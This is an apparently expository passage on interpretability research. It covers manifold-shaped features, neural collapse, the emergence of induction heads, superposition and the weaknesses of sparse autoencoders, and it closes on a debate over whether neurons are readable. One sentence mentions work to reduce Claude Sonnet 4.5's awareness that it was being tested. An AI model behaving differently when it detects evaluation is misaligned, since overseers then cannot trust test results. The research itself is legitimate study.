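Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between giving each of the 150 counts its own dimension, which would be wasteful, and placing them all on a single line, which would be too limited. A linear readout can peak at a count of 42 if the counts lie on a curve, but along a straight line it can only rise or fall steadily.

*Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) describes another shape, a sphere of stars, which its researchers believe is the first irreducible curved surface found in a language model. Even these shapes could be built from one-dimensional features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that a curve can arise from many such features whose activations are correlated. The curve that represents character count in Claude fits that description, since ten overlapping features, each active over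 a range of counts, reproduced it closely. Whether the real unit is the curve or the ten features is partly a matter of definition.

The weak version of the hypothesis is consistent with all of this. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) found that much of the structure in Qwen 3.5 was one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated shapes. No theory yet predicts which concepts will be straight. The best clue suggests that it depends on the training data. Lee and colleagues describe experiments in which a linear map could take a model from a country to its capital but not from a company to its chief executive, although the model had learned both relations well. Linear maps tended to work when the two names often appeared together in the training text. This is only a correlation, and no one knows whether making a pair more frequent would straighten its representation.

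## When abstractions appear in training and whether they last

The view that the statistics of text determine what a network learns relies on different contexts sharing continuations. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), two of whom had defended this view a year earlier, point out a difficulty with it in *Structure Before Collapse*. Almost every long context occurs only once in the training text, so the network sees it with only one next token.

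In the data-sparsity matrix, two such contexts have identical columns if their next tokens are the same. Any two different next tokens give columns with a cosine of −1/(*V* − 1). Suppose the text continues "Mary broke the" with "cup", "Tom smashed the" with "vase" and "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The first context's column is then exactly as far from the second's as from the third's. If all tokens are equally common, the modes of the matrix also have equal strength, so there is no strongest pattern to learn first. Yet trained networks do represent what the first two contexts have in common, so if the matrix doesn't contain that information, the networks must get it from somewhere else.

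### Neural collapse

One theory even predicts the opposite of what networks seem to do. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse in image classifiers trained until their loss was almost zero. All the images with one label ended up with nearly the same final vector, and the vectors for different labels ended up equally far apart, so cars were as far from trucks as from dogs. With three labels, the vectors point 120 degrees apart. With four, they point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and with *K* labels, every pair has a cosine of −1/(*K* − 1).

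This follows from the cross-entropy loss when each example has one correct label. Suppose the output vectors sum to zero, as they do in the collapsed arrangement. The scores for any example then also sum to zero, so if the correct label has score *c*, the wrong ones have an average score of −*c*/(*K* − 1). The loss is

log(1 + Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ − *c*)), over all wrong labels *j*

For a given correct-label score *c*, the loss is lowest when all the wrong scores are equal. Suppose a picture of a car gives "car" a score of 1. If "truck" and "dog" both score −0.5, the loss is 0.37. If "truck" scores 0 and "dog" scores −1, the loss is 0.41, so treating a car as more like a truck than a dog increases the loss. The loss also falls as *c* rises, and for a vector of fixed length, *c* is highest when the vector points the same way as the correct output vector. All examples with the same label therefore end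 up with the same vector.

The usual theory assumes, as Zhao and Thrampoulidis did, that training can move each example's vector freely.

### Colours and shapes

To find out what transformers do, Zhao and colleagues made up a small language with known similarities. Each of its 800 examples has three tokens: a unique ID number, a shade such as "dark red", and a kind of shape such as "small circle". The ID numbers make every context different. The network has to predict one of eight labels, one for each combination of two colours and four shapes. The label for a red circle is a single token with no built-in connection to the label for a red square, and no token stands for red in general.

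The researchers calculated the dot product of every pair of final-layer vectors for the 800 examples, then correlated these values with two ideal tables. In the table for meaning, an entry is 2 if two examples share both colour and shape, 1 if they share only one, and 0 if they share neither. In the table for collapse, an entry is 1 if two examples have the same label and 0 otherwise.

In transformers of 24 sizes, trained for 10,000 passes through the data, the correlation with meaning rose early, in some networks almost to 1, and then declined. The correlation with collapse kept rising. In the largest network, red circles were visibly closer to red squares than to blue squares after 30 passes, but this difference had faded by the end. The largest networks went furthest in both stages, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the early structure. This order is the reverse of grokking, in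 which networks memorise answers first. It resembles the order in the networks that started with a factored code and later moved away from it.

The two ideal tables overlap because examples with the same label also share both attributes, so a fully collapsed network would still have a correlation of 0.71 with the table for meaning. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs with different labels, which would all be equally similar in a fully collapsed network, and found the same rise and fall.

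The pattern also appeared in two more realistic languages, but the late stage was less complete. In one, the classes of the subject and the verb together determined the object, and some classes were much more common than others. After 10,000 passes, some similarities between different labels remained, probably because of the uneven frequencies. In the other, brackets marked a sentence's tree structure, and a word's position in the tree determined whether it mattered for the answer. Groups based on meaning were still faintly visible at the end, especially in networks with only 8 or 16 dimensions.

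Zhao and colleagues' amended theory drops the assumption that each context vector moves freely. In their model, a context's vector is the sum of one vector for each of its features, such as its ID, "red" and "circle", rescaled to length 1. A correction for one red circle changes the vector for "red", and so moves every other red example too. They proved that if the network starts out with nearly equal probabilities for all labels, the first step of gradient descent moves an example with label *y* approximately in the direction

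*w*ᵧ + *m* Σₖ (number of attributes that labels *k* and *y* share) × *w*ₖ

where *w*ₖ is the output vector of label *k* and *m* is the number of examples per label. With *m* = 5, a red circle moves 11 units towards its own output vector, 5 units towards those of the blue circle and the three other red shapes, and none towards those of the remaining three labels. Examples that share an attribute therefore move in similar directions.

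Later, the ID numbers become the main influence on the vectors. Because each example has its own ID, the network can eventually place each vector where the loss is lowest, which is at its label's output vector. Zhao and colleagues proved that the best solution is fully collapsed, but they assumed that gradient descent reaches it. Without the rescaling, the structure based on meaning would remain permanently. In simulations, the model went through both stages with no attention and only one hidden layer, so neither attention nor depth is necessary for them.

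This resolves the puzzle within the statistical view. Whole contexts in the colour language share nothing, but the tokens "dark red" and "light red" both occur with the four red labels and never with the blue ones. A table of single tokens and labels therefore contains structure that a table of whole contexts lacks. A network can use this structure because it computes every context vector from the same weights. The new model's main weakness is that it ignores word order, so it can't explain how a network learns abstractions that depend on order.

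### Whether language models reach the late stage

A large language model can't collapse completely, because placing *K* vectors equally far apart takes at least *K* − 1 dimensions, and its vocabulary has many more tokens than its final vectors have dimensions. Tokens also differ enormously in frequency. The networks in the experiments were trained on the same examples 10,000 times, while a language model is typically trained on most of its text only once or a few times, so it has little opportunity to memorise which token followed each context.

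Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the late stage occurs when most of the data is new. They also point out that the first few tokens of a passage often recur with different continuations. These short contexts might give a model its first information about meaning, or they might be too small a part of the training text to matter. Collapse would not necessarily be harmful. In image classifiers, it tends to accompany good performance on new images, and *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) took early steps towards extending this link to language models.

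Researchers had seen early structure fade before. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, compared a recurrent language model throughout its training with networks trained to predict parts of speech, word meanings or the topic of an article. The model's word vectors gradually became less similar to those of the other networks, perhaps because simple properties useful for any language task were giving way to more specialised ones. The recurrent layers were most similar to those of the part-of-speech network, and their similarity to the topic network took longest to settle.

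The largest study of word vectors found some decline in modern models, but no collapse. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, examined 153 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B. At each, they correlated the distances between word vectors with human ratings of how similar words are, and with grammatical categories. In Pythia, the correlation with one set of ratings was close to its final value after about 7 percent of training. The correlations with parts of speech, dictionary tags and verb classes peaked at around 15 percent and then settled somewhat lower. But a measure that combined parts of speech with dictionary tags rose for longer, and in OLMo the correlation with parts of speech never declined.

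Later training also added structure. The words that moved closest together after the peak were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals. By the end of training, the 100 most common words had lost all trace of their random starting vectors, while less common words kept some. This suggests that rare words were further behind in training. Still, the evidence is indirect, because neural collapse is about the vectors for contexts, and these are vectors for single words.

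Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, looked at activations in the middle layer instead. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once. The checkpoints share one list of features, but each feature can have a different direction at each checkpoint, so researchers can follow it through training. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would weaken the model's preference for the right verb form, as in "the keys are" over "the keys is". They calculated what share of the feature's total effect came from each checkpoint.

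Pythia-1B's accuracy on such sentences rose from about 50 percent to over 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. The features that mattered early mostly detected particular tokens. One responded to the word piece "ans", as in "vans", and its share fell from 0.53 at 1 billion tokens to 0.33 at 4 billion and 0.15 at 286 billion. Another responded to nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance", and its share rose from 0 to 0.18 and then 0.82 at the same points. So the model was still acquiring grammatical features long after its accuracy had levelled off, which is the opposite of what we would expect from collapse.

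In BLOOM, a model trained on many languages, early checkpoints often had separate features for different languages. Later, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared many more of the features that mattered most for grammatical agreement. Hindi shared fewer, and most of those it shared responded to punctuation or brackets.

The numbers can make the descriptions of these features seem more certain than they are. The researchers wrote the descriptions by hand after looking at the passages that activated each feature most, and they estimated most of the effects from gradients instead of removing the features. The results also come from one layer and a few checkpoints. Still, neither this study nor the one on word vectors shows any sign that large models lose their abstractions by the end of training. In the colour language, earlier layers could keep the structure based on meaning after the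 final layer had lost much of it, so one would expect it to last longest in a middle layer.

### Induction heads

The best-known abstraction with a date in training is a circuit for continuing repeated sequences. It consists of two attention heads in different layers, and the second is called the induction head. Suppose a model reads

Zara Okoro met Tom . Zara

and has to predict the next token. At "Okoro", a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and copies "Zara" into the residual stream. The stream at "Okoro" now also contains the information that "Zara" came before it. At the second "Zara", the induction head searches for a position that "Zara" came before. The query matches the key at "Okoro", and the head copies "Okoro" to the current position, which raises its score as the next token.

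A single layer of ordinary attention can't do this. Before the first head acts, the residual stream at "Okoro" contains nothing about "Zara", so a query for "Zara" has nothing to match there. The query could match the earlier "Zara", but the head would then copy "Zara" instead of the name that followed it.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies these heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens. The circuit works even on these sequences, which the model has never seen before. A table of which words go together could not produce this result, so the model has learned a rule that applies to any pair of tokens.

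"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) studied 34 transformers. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which was 1 or 2 percent of training for the large models. Over the same period, these models became much better at using long contexts. Beforehand, the loss on the 500th token of a passage was less than 0.15 nats lower than the loss on the 50th. Afterwards it was about 0.4 nats lower, so the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. This difference stayed roughly constant for the rest of training.

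The change produced a visible bump in the loss curve. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Later theory explains why the circuit takes so long to form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) gave a simplified two-layer transformer a list of *N* items, each followed by its label, and asked for the label of one of them. They proved that if all weights start at zero, training can change the network in only 19 independent ways, however large it is. In experiments, only three of these mattered, and together they formed an induction head. When training could change only these three, the circuit formed slightly faster.

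The three parts develop in reverse order, starting at the output. Before training, each head gives equal weight to every token it can attend to, so the second head returns an average of the whole list. The correct label makes up only about 1/*N* of this average, but that is enough for the output layer to start copying whatever the second head returns. The second head can then learn to find the right label, because even an untrained first head mixes a trace of each item into the label after it. The first head gets a strong training signal to attend to the previous token only once the second head uses this trace.

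Each weak signal slows learning. The output layer needs time proportional to *N*. The second head depends on two signals, each diluted by about *N*, so it and the whole circuit need time proportional to *N*². A list twice as long takes about four times as long to learn. The proof covers only the three parts and a task that always asks about the last item, but the researchers found that their simulations matched it. They suggest that natural text may speed up learning because words tend to recur in clusters, which shortens the distance between repetitions.

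### Timing and cause

Induction heads and other ways of using the context may appear together because they have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that models may first learn to combine layers at this point in training, which would make both possible. They had only about 15 checkpoints for their large models, too few to separate changes that happen close together.

They therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In the modified models, each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

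new key at *j* = *a* × (key at *j*) + (1 − *a*) × (key at *j* − 1)

where each head learns its own *a*, between 0 and 1. This replaces the work of the first head, so one layer should be enough. One-layer models did then get much better at using long contexts, which ordinary one-layer models never did, and deeper models improved earlier than usual. Removing the induction heads from small models without MLPs also eliminated almost all of their ability to use long contexts. Together, these results are strong evidence of cause in small models. The researchers had no such removals for their largest ones, where the evidence is mostly that the changes coincided.

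Interventions can also show how the parts of a circuit depend on each other. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small network that learned a similar labelling task. The network first chose at random between the two labels in the context, and then its accuracy jumped to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed. Blocking the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points, as long as the second layer still received their information. The first-layer heads therefore contributed almost entirely through the second layer.

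Dates based on a model's predictions can also be too late, because a hidden vector can contain information that the unembedding does not yet express, as with "The keys to the cabinet". He and colleagues found that after 512 training steps of Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly from the final hidden vector whether a subject was singular or plural, but the model's own choices of verb form were no better than chance. Replacing the model's unembedding with one from another intermediate checkpoint didn't help.

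This matters for induction heads because the unembedding reorganises at nearly the same stage of training, which could explain part of the improvement in the loss. The estimate of when the heads form is more reliable, since Olsson and colleagues also measured where the heads attended, which doesn't depend on the unembedding.

He and colleagues tested whether the unembedding affects this timing by training three networks of 31 million weights that differed only in how fast the unembedding learned. Each fourfold increase in its learning rate halved the number of steps its typical feature took to reach full strength, from 128 to 64 to 32. Each increase also shortened the delay between when a probe could read information about the next token and when the network's predictions reflected it. After 270 million tokens, the fastest network's loss was 1.20 below the middle one's, but after 10 billion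 tokens all three losses were within 0.06 of each other. The effect may be smaller in large models because the unembedding holds a smaller share of their weights (about 10 percent in Pythia-1B, compared with about 42 percent in these networks).

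## Why large networks are opaque: features packed into shared neurons

Nanda and colleagues could describe the modular addition network almost completely because the network's method occupied only ten directions among 512 neurons. The same training procedure seems to give large language models orderly structure too, such as months arranged in a circle and attention heads that continue repeated sequences, but researchers can interpret only fragments of it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes near-complete reverse-engineering of these models as still far out of reach.

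The most influential explanation for why large networks are opaque is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If this is right, large models contain well-defined features, but looking at one neuron at a time won't reveal them.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do this. Their networks didn't predict tokens. Each one received a list *x* of features, most of them zero and the rest between 0 and 1, compressed it into fewer dimensions, and then tried to restore it:

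*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is one feature's direction. To restore a feature, the network takes the dot product of its direction with *h*, adds a bias, and replaces any negative result with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

With five equally important features, two dimensions, and each feature active 5 percent of the time, the best networks arranged the directions in a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so they overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31. The others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, and every direction has length 1, the dot products are

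(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

ReLU removes the negative numbers. A negative bias can remove the two false signals of 0.31, and longer directions can make up for what the bias takes from the true signal. With a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447,

feature 1: 1.447 × 1 − 0.447 = 1

each neighbour: 1.447 × 0.309 − 0.447 = 0

The network restores the list perfectly, although a weaker activation of 0.5 would come out as only 0.28.

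The network makes errors when two features are active together. Suppose features 1 and 3 both have a value of 1. Each gets 1.447 × (1 − 0.809) − 0.447 = −0.17, which ReLU turns into zero. Feature 2, which lies between them and is absent from the input, gets 1.447 × (0.309 + 0.309) − 0.447 = 0.45. The output therefore omits both active features and includes an absent one.

Rare features seldom collide like this. If each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the others, the benefit of storing one is roughly proportional to *p*, but a given pair collides with probability *p*². Halving *p* therefore roughly halves the benefit but quarters the average error from collisions. The table gives the average squared error for three arrangements of five equally important features, assuming active features always have a value of 1.

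| How often each feature is active | Two features stored separately, three ignored | Four features in two opposite pairs, one ignored | Five features in a pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Opposite pairs do well because ReLU removes negative overlaps, so a pair causes errors only when both features are active. Elhage and colleagues found the same order in networks whose five features differed in importance. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When they were zero 80 percent of the time, it stored four as two opposite pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five in a pentagon.

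Without ReLU, packing never pays. The loss is then roughly

Σ *I*ᵢ(1 − |*W*ᵢ|²)² + Σ *I*ⱼ(*W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)²

where *I* is a feature's importance and the second sum covers all pairs of different features. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the second is the cost of overlap, which is the same for positive and negative overlaps.

Gradient descent lengthens the directions of poorly stored features to reduce errors on them, and pushes directions apart to reduce false signals. When features rarely coincide and ReLU removes most of the false signals, this push is weak, and the directions of extra features can grow. Gradient descent doesn't always find the best arrangement, so in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the one with the lowest loss.

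### From five features to a large model

Large networks have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If 100 other features are active with a value of 1, their overlaps with a given feature partly cancel and add up to about √100 × 0.016 = 0.16, which is small enough for a bias to remove most of the time. If 4,096 are active, the total is about 1, as large as the signal. So packing still works only if a small share of the features are active at once. This is plausible for language, since most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King, for example.

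Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks to calculate the absolute values of packed features, so networks can do at least some computation on packed features as well as store them. They suggest that a real network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. On this view, which is the strongest form of the superposition explanation, the larger network would be easy to interpret, but researchers only have the compressed version.

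The best evidence from full-sized models is indirect. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) varied how much toy models packed their features into shared dimensions. When the models stored all their features with overlaps, called strong superposition, the loss was inversely proportional to the number of dimensions for a wide range of feature frequencies, because squared overlaps shrink at that rate as dimensions are added. The paper also found strong superposition in four families of open language models, whose losses fell with model width at about the same rate.

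However, other theories also predict that loss falls smoothly as models grow. Some overlap is unavoidable when more than 50,000 tokens share at most a few thousand dimensions, but that doesn't show that the abstract features in the middle layers overlap in the same way.

### Neurons with several meanings

Suppose feature 1 of the pentagon points along the first of the two hidden dimensions. That dimension has a value of 1 when feature 1 is active, 0.31 for feature 2 or 5, and −0.81 for feature 3 or 4. Someone who looked only at this dimension would see it respond to all five features.

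Researchers had seen similar behaviour in real networks and called neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. One well-known neuron in an image model was active for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Elhage and colleagues observed that neurons with one clear meaning seemed rare in large language models. If a network has more features than neurons, the features can't all have their own neuron.

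Neurons can also have several meanings without superposition. Suppose a network stores two features in two neurons, along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions are perpendicular and each feature could have its own neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that nobody has measured how much this and other causes contribute to polysemantic neurons in a trained model.

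Researchers therefore disagree about how firmly to attribute this opacity to superposition. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, say there is "ample evidence" for superposition in neural networks. Barez and colleagues say that it remains a hypothesis in large language models, and Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that it was the wrong explanation for the best-known examples.

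### Recovering features with a sparse autoencoder

If features share neurons, researchers need another way to separate them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text, record its activations *h* at one layer, and train a second network on them. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, it computes

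*z* = σ(*W*ₑₙ꜀*h* + *b*ₑₙ꜀)

*ĥ* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

Here *z* contains one non-negative number for each feature in a list much longer than *h*, and the columns of *W*_dec are the features' directions. The basic version minimises

|*h* − *ĥ*|² + α × (sum of the entries of *z*)

The first term rewards an accurate copy of the activations, and the second rewards using few features.

The pentagon shows why the second term matters. If feature 1 is active, *h* = (1, 0). An autoencoder that has learned the five directions, each of length 1, can reproduce this exactly as feature 1 with a value of 1, or as features 2 and 5 with values of 1.62 each. The entries of *z* sum to 1 in the first case and 3.24 in the second, so the penalty favours the correct answer. The penalty favours a wrong answer when features 1 and 3 are both active with a value of 1, because their directions add up to 0.62 times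 the direction of feature 2. Using feature 2 alone gives a sum of 0.62, while using the two real features gives 2. The autoencoder therefore relies on features rarely being active together, which is also what makes packing worthwhile.

The penalty also makes the values of *z* too small. Many newer versions instead keep a fixed number of the largest entries and set the rest to zero.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used autoencoders to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. According to *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), later work on large models found abstract features that applied across languages and weren't tied to particular words. Google DeepMind's interpretability team credits autoencoders with some unexpected discoveries, including that models represent whether they can recall facts about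 a person or thing. These results are good evidence that directions can be easier to understand than neurons, but they don't show that the features an autoencoder finds are the ones the model uses.

### What autoencoders get wrong

Autoencoders don't fully reproduce the activations. The DeepMind team describes "significant approximation error which shows no signs of going away". The missing part may contain features that no one has identified, and it complicates experiments. If researchers edit *z* to get *z*′ and replace *h* with the autoencoder's output, they change the feature and delete the missing part at the same time. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, recommend separating these effects by adding only the change:

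*h*′ = *h* + *W*_dec(*z*′ − *z*)

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the length of its feature list. With a longer list, it may split one feature for dogs into several for different breeds, and there is no obvious length at which to stop.

The sparsity penalty can also keep a general feature from activating when a more specific one does. Suppose a model represents a poodle by adding two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "dog" and one for what is particular to poodles. Using a separate feature for each gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single feature pointing along their sum gives only √2 ≈ 1.41. The autoencoder can therefore reduce the penalty by learning a poodle feature that includes the dog direction. Its dog feature then doesn't activate on poodles, although the model still represents them as dogs. Researchers call this absorption. *From Geometric Recovery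 to Causal Validation* (2026) attributes it to the sparsity objective whenever concepts form a hierarchy, and reports that changing the size or sparsity of the autoencoder doesn't solve it.

Different autoencoder training runs also produce some different features. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

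Removing unstable features damaged the copied activations and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely they were active. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned word fragments 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable ones. But the unstable features weren't just noise, because as a group they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Each run divided that region differently, so an autoencoder may find the right region without finding a unique set of features in it.

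Results in practical uses have also been disappointing. In one comparison that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, researchers tried to control which language a Llama model wrote in. Steering with the average difference between the model's activations scored 84.5, while steering with the corresponding difference between autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

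The DeepMind team had expected classifiers built on a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but they mostly did not. Using autoencoders to make models unlearn information also gave poor results. The team therefore gave autoencoder research lower priority, though it still considers autoencoders powerful for exploring a model without knowing what to look for. It also cites Anthropic's attempt to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware that it was being tested, in which autoencoders did no better than a direction calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

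These failures don't refute superposition, because an autoencoder can miss features that are known to exist. In an artificial test with 128 known features, one type of autoencoder recovered 98.4 percent of them when it kept 20 entries per input, but only 23.4 percent when it kept 50. Researchers have no list of the true features in a language model to check against. They also can't rely on how interpretable the features look, since autoencoders fitted to random networks can get similar interpretability scores.

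### Overlap that carries meaning

Elhage and colleagues first described superposition as a compromise in which features overlap because the network lacks room to keep them apart. *Transformers learn factored representations*, which shares several authors with the belief-state experiments, argues that overlap sometimes serves a purpose, because within the subspace for one source it encodes similarity between predictions.

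Beliefs over the three states of Mess3 occupy a triangle. The directions from its centre to any two corners are 120 degrees apart, so their overlap, measured by cosine similarity, is −0.5. This overlap is useful because the three probabilities must sum to one, so more belief in one state means less in the other two combined. Two passages that lead to similar beliefs also have similar activations, which is appropriate because they have similar continuations.

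We should therefore not expect a larger network to remove the overlap, and the transformer with 480 dimensions still used only about two for each source. The researchers say this invalidates an assumption behind sparse autoencoders, that all concepts would be perpendicular if the network had enough dimensions. Beliefs also violate the assumption that few features are active at once, since a belief of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) involves all three corners. The objection is strong for related quantities like these, but the same network represented independent sources in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Because it had enough dimensions to do so, the experiment doesn't show what happens when a network has too few dimensions for all its unrelated features.

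Overlap can be useful even in an autoencoder like the one Elhage and colleagues studied. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained such networks to reconstruct lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so when both are present, the overlap between their directions helps the network restore "Christmas". The directions for the months formed a circle, as they do in the co-occurrence theory of Karkada and colleagues.

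Weight decay encourages this arrangement. Storing *n* features separately enough for ReLU to remove the interference requires a sum of squared weights of about *n*, while using correlations to restore them from *m* dimensions requires only about *m*. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the first sum is about ten times the second. In the experiments, related words formed clear clusters in 200 dimensions and weaker ones in 800, but adding weight decay brought the clusters back.

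The two studies differ on what happens when a network has enough dimensions to store its features separately. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network on 12 features with circular correlations. Given 12 dimensions, it stored each feature separately and the circle disappeared. The belief-state geometry, however, remained in the 480-dimensional transformer. The difference in tasks could explain this. An autoencoder has to reconstruct every feature exactly, so it benefits from keeping them apart, while a next-token predictor gains nothing by separating passages that have the same continuations.

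If related features form a shape, a list of separate directions can hide it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* trained autoencoders on artificial activations built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. The autoencoders captured the subspaces of these shapes best at an intermediate level of sparsity. At other levels, recovering the shapes required further analysis of the learned features.

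## Whether neurons in large models are readable after all

Researchers need a sparse autoencoder only if the neurons make no sense on their own. Nick Cammarata, who now works at the AI interpretability startup Goodfire, helped build the case that they don't. In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argued that this case rested on misread examples and weak tools, and that people can understand most neurons in large models directly, but presented this as a working hypothesis. Two more technical studies supporting it followed in November, along with considerable criticism.

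### The image network behind the original case

Much of the early evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah also found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing "car" in a combination of neurons that later neurons could decode.

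Cammarata now reports that no later neuron decodes this combination. If so, the circuit is not an example of packing, which is useful only if something later separates the features again, as the output layer does in the pentagon network. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of this kind. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata also now thinks the famous neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share.

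To explain the last layer, Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes that other researchers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. The network's size and training data stayed the same, but 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, so a shortage of neurons can't have made the original layer so confusing. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single neuron covered many kinds of car in the small versions, while separate neurons covered specific cars in the large ones. Superposition predicts instead that a network short of neurons will put unrelated things in the same neuron.

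The comparison is well designed, but it depends on Cammarata's own judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret. It also concerns the late layers, and there is contrary evidence from the early ones. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders split some mixed neurons in the early layers into clearer features and found detectors for curves at angles that no known neuron covered. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, another early image network, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did.

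### Neurons that grow offshoots

Some neurons in language models still seem to have several unrelated meanings. Cammarata attributes most of these to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first learns one pattern and then extends it step by step to related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy". Later in training it also responded to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it combined two unrelated things, even though each step was small.

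If this is the usual cause, researchers can learn something from which features a neuron combines. Under superposition they would learn almost nothing from it, because the network could have assigned features to neurons in many other ways that worked nearly as well.

People can find a link between almost any two things after the fact, so watching a neuron develop during training is a better check than inspecting it afterwards. Cammarata says that in every case examined so far, the new things a neuron starts responding to are related to what it already responded to. But these cases don't show how often neurons start responding to something unrelated.

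### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's figures for language models count neuron poles instead of neurons. In the original transformer, a neuron's activation could not be negative. In newer models such as Qwen3, each neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the residual stream *h*:

activation = SiLU(*g*·*h*) × (*u*·*h*)

Here *g* and *u* are learned vectors, and SiLU(*x*) = *x*/(1 + exp(−*x*)), which is close to *x* for large positive numbers and close to zero for large negative ones. The first factor, SiLU(*g*·*h*), acts as a gate. If *g*·*h* is 2, the gate is 1.76, so the activation is 5.3 when *u*·*h* is 3 and −5.3 when *u*·*h* is −3. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed output vector *w* to the residual stream, so these two activations change the stream in opposite directions. A neuron pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, and a neuron's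 two poles can have different functions.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and the researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. Earlier estimates were far lower. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. These studies used different models and scoring methods, and the differences in scoring may explain much of the increase.

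Cammarata concedes that the new figures depend on where researchers set the thresholds, above all the one below which they ignore an activation. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and a strict rater could count these as further jobs. The audit's software can also make a neuron look less readable than it is. It assigned the same neuron some unrelated jobs because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97 percent of cases were not arbitrary mixtures.

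### Removing, describing and simulating neurons

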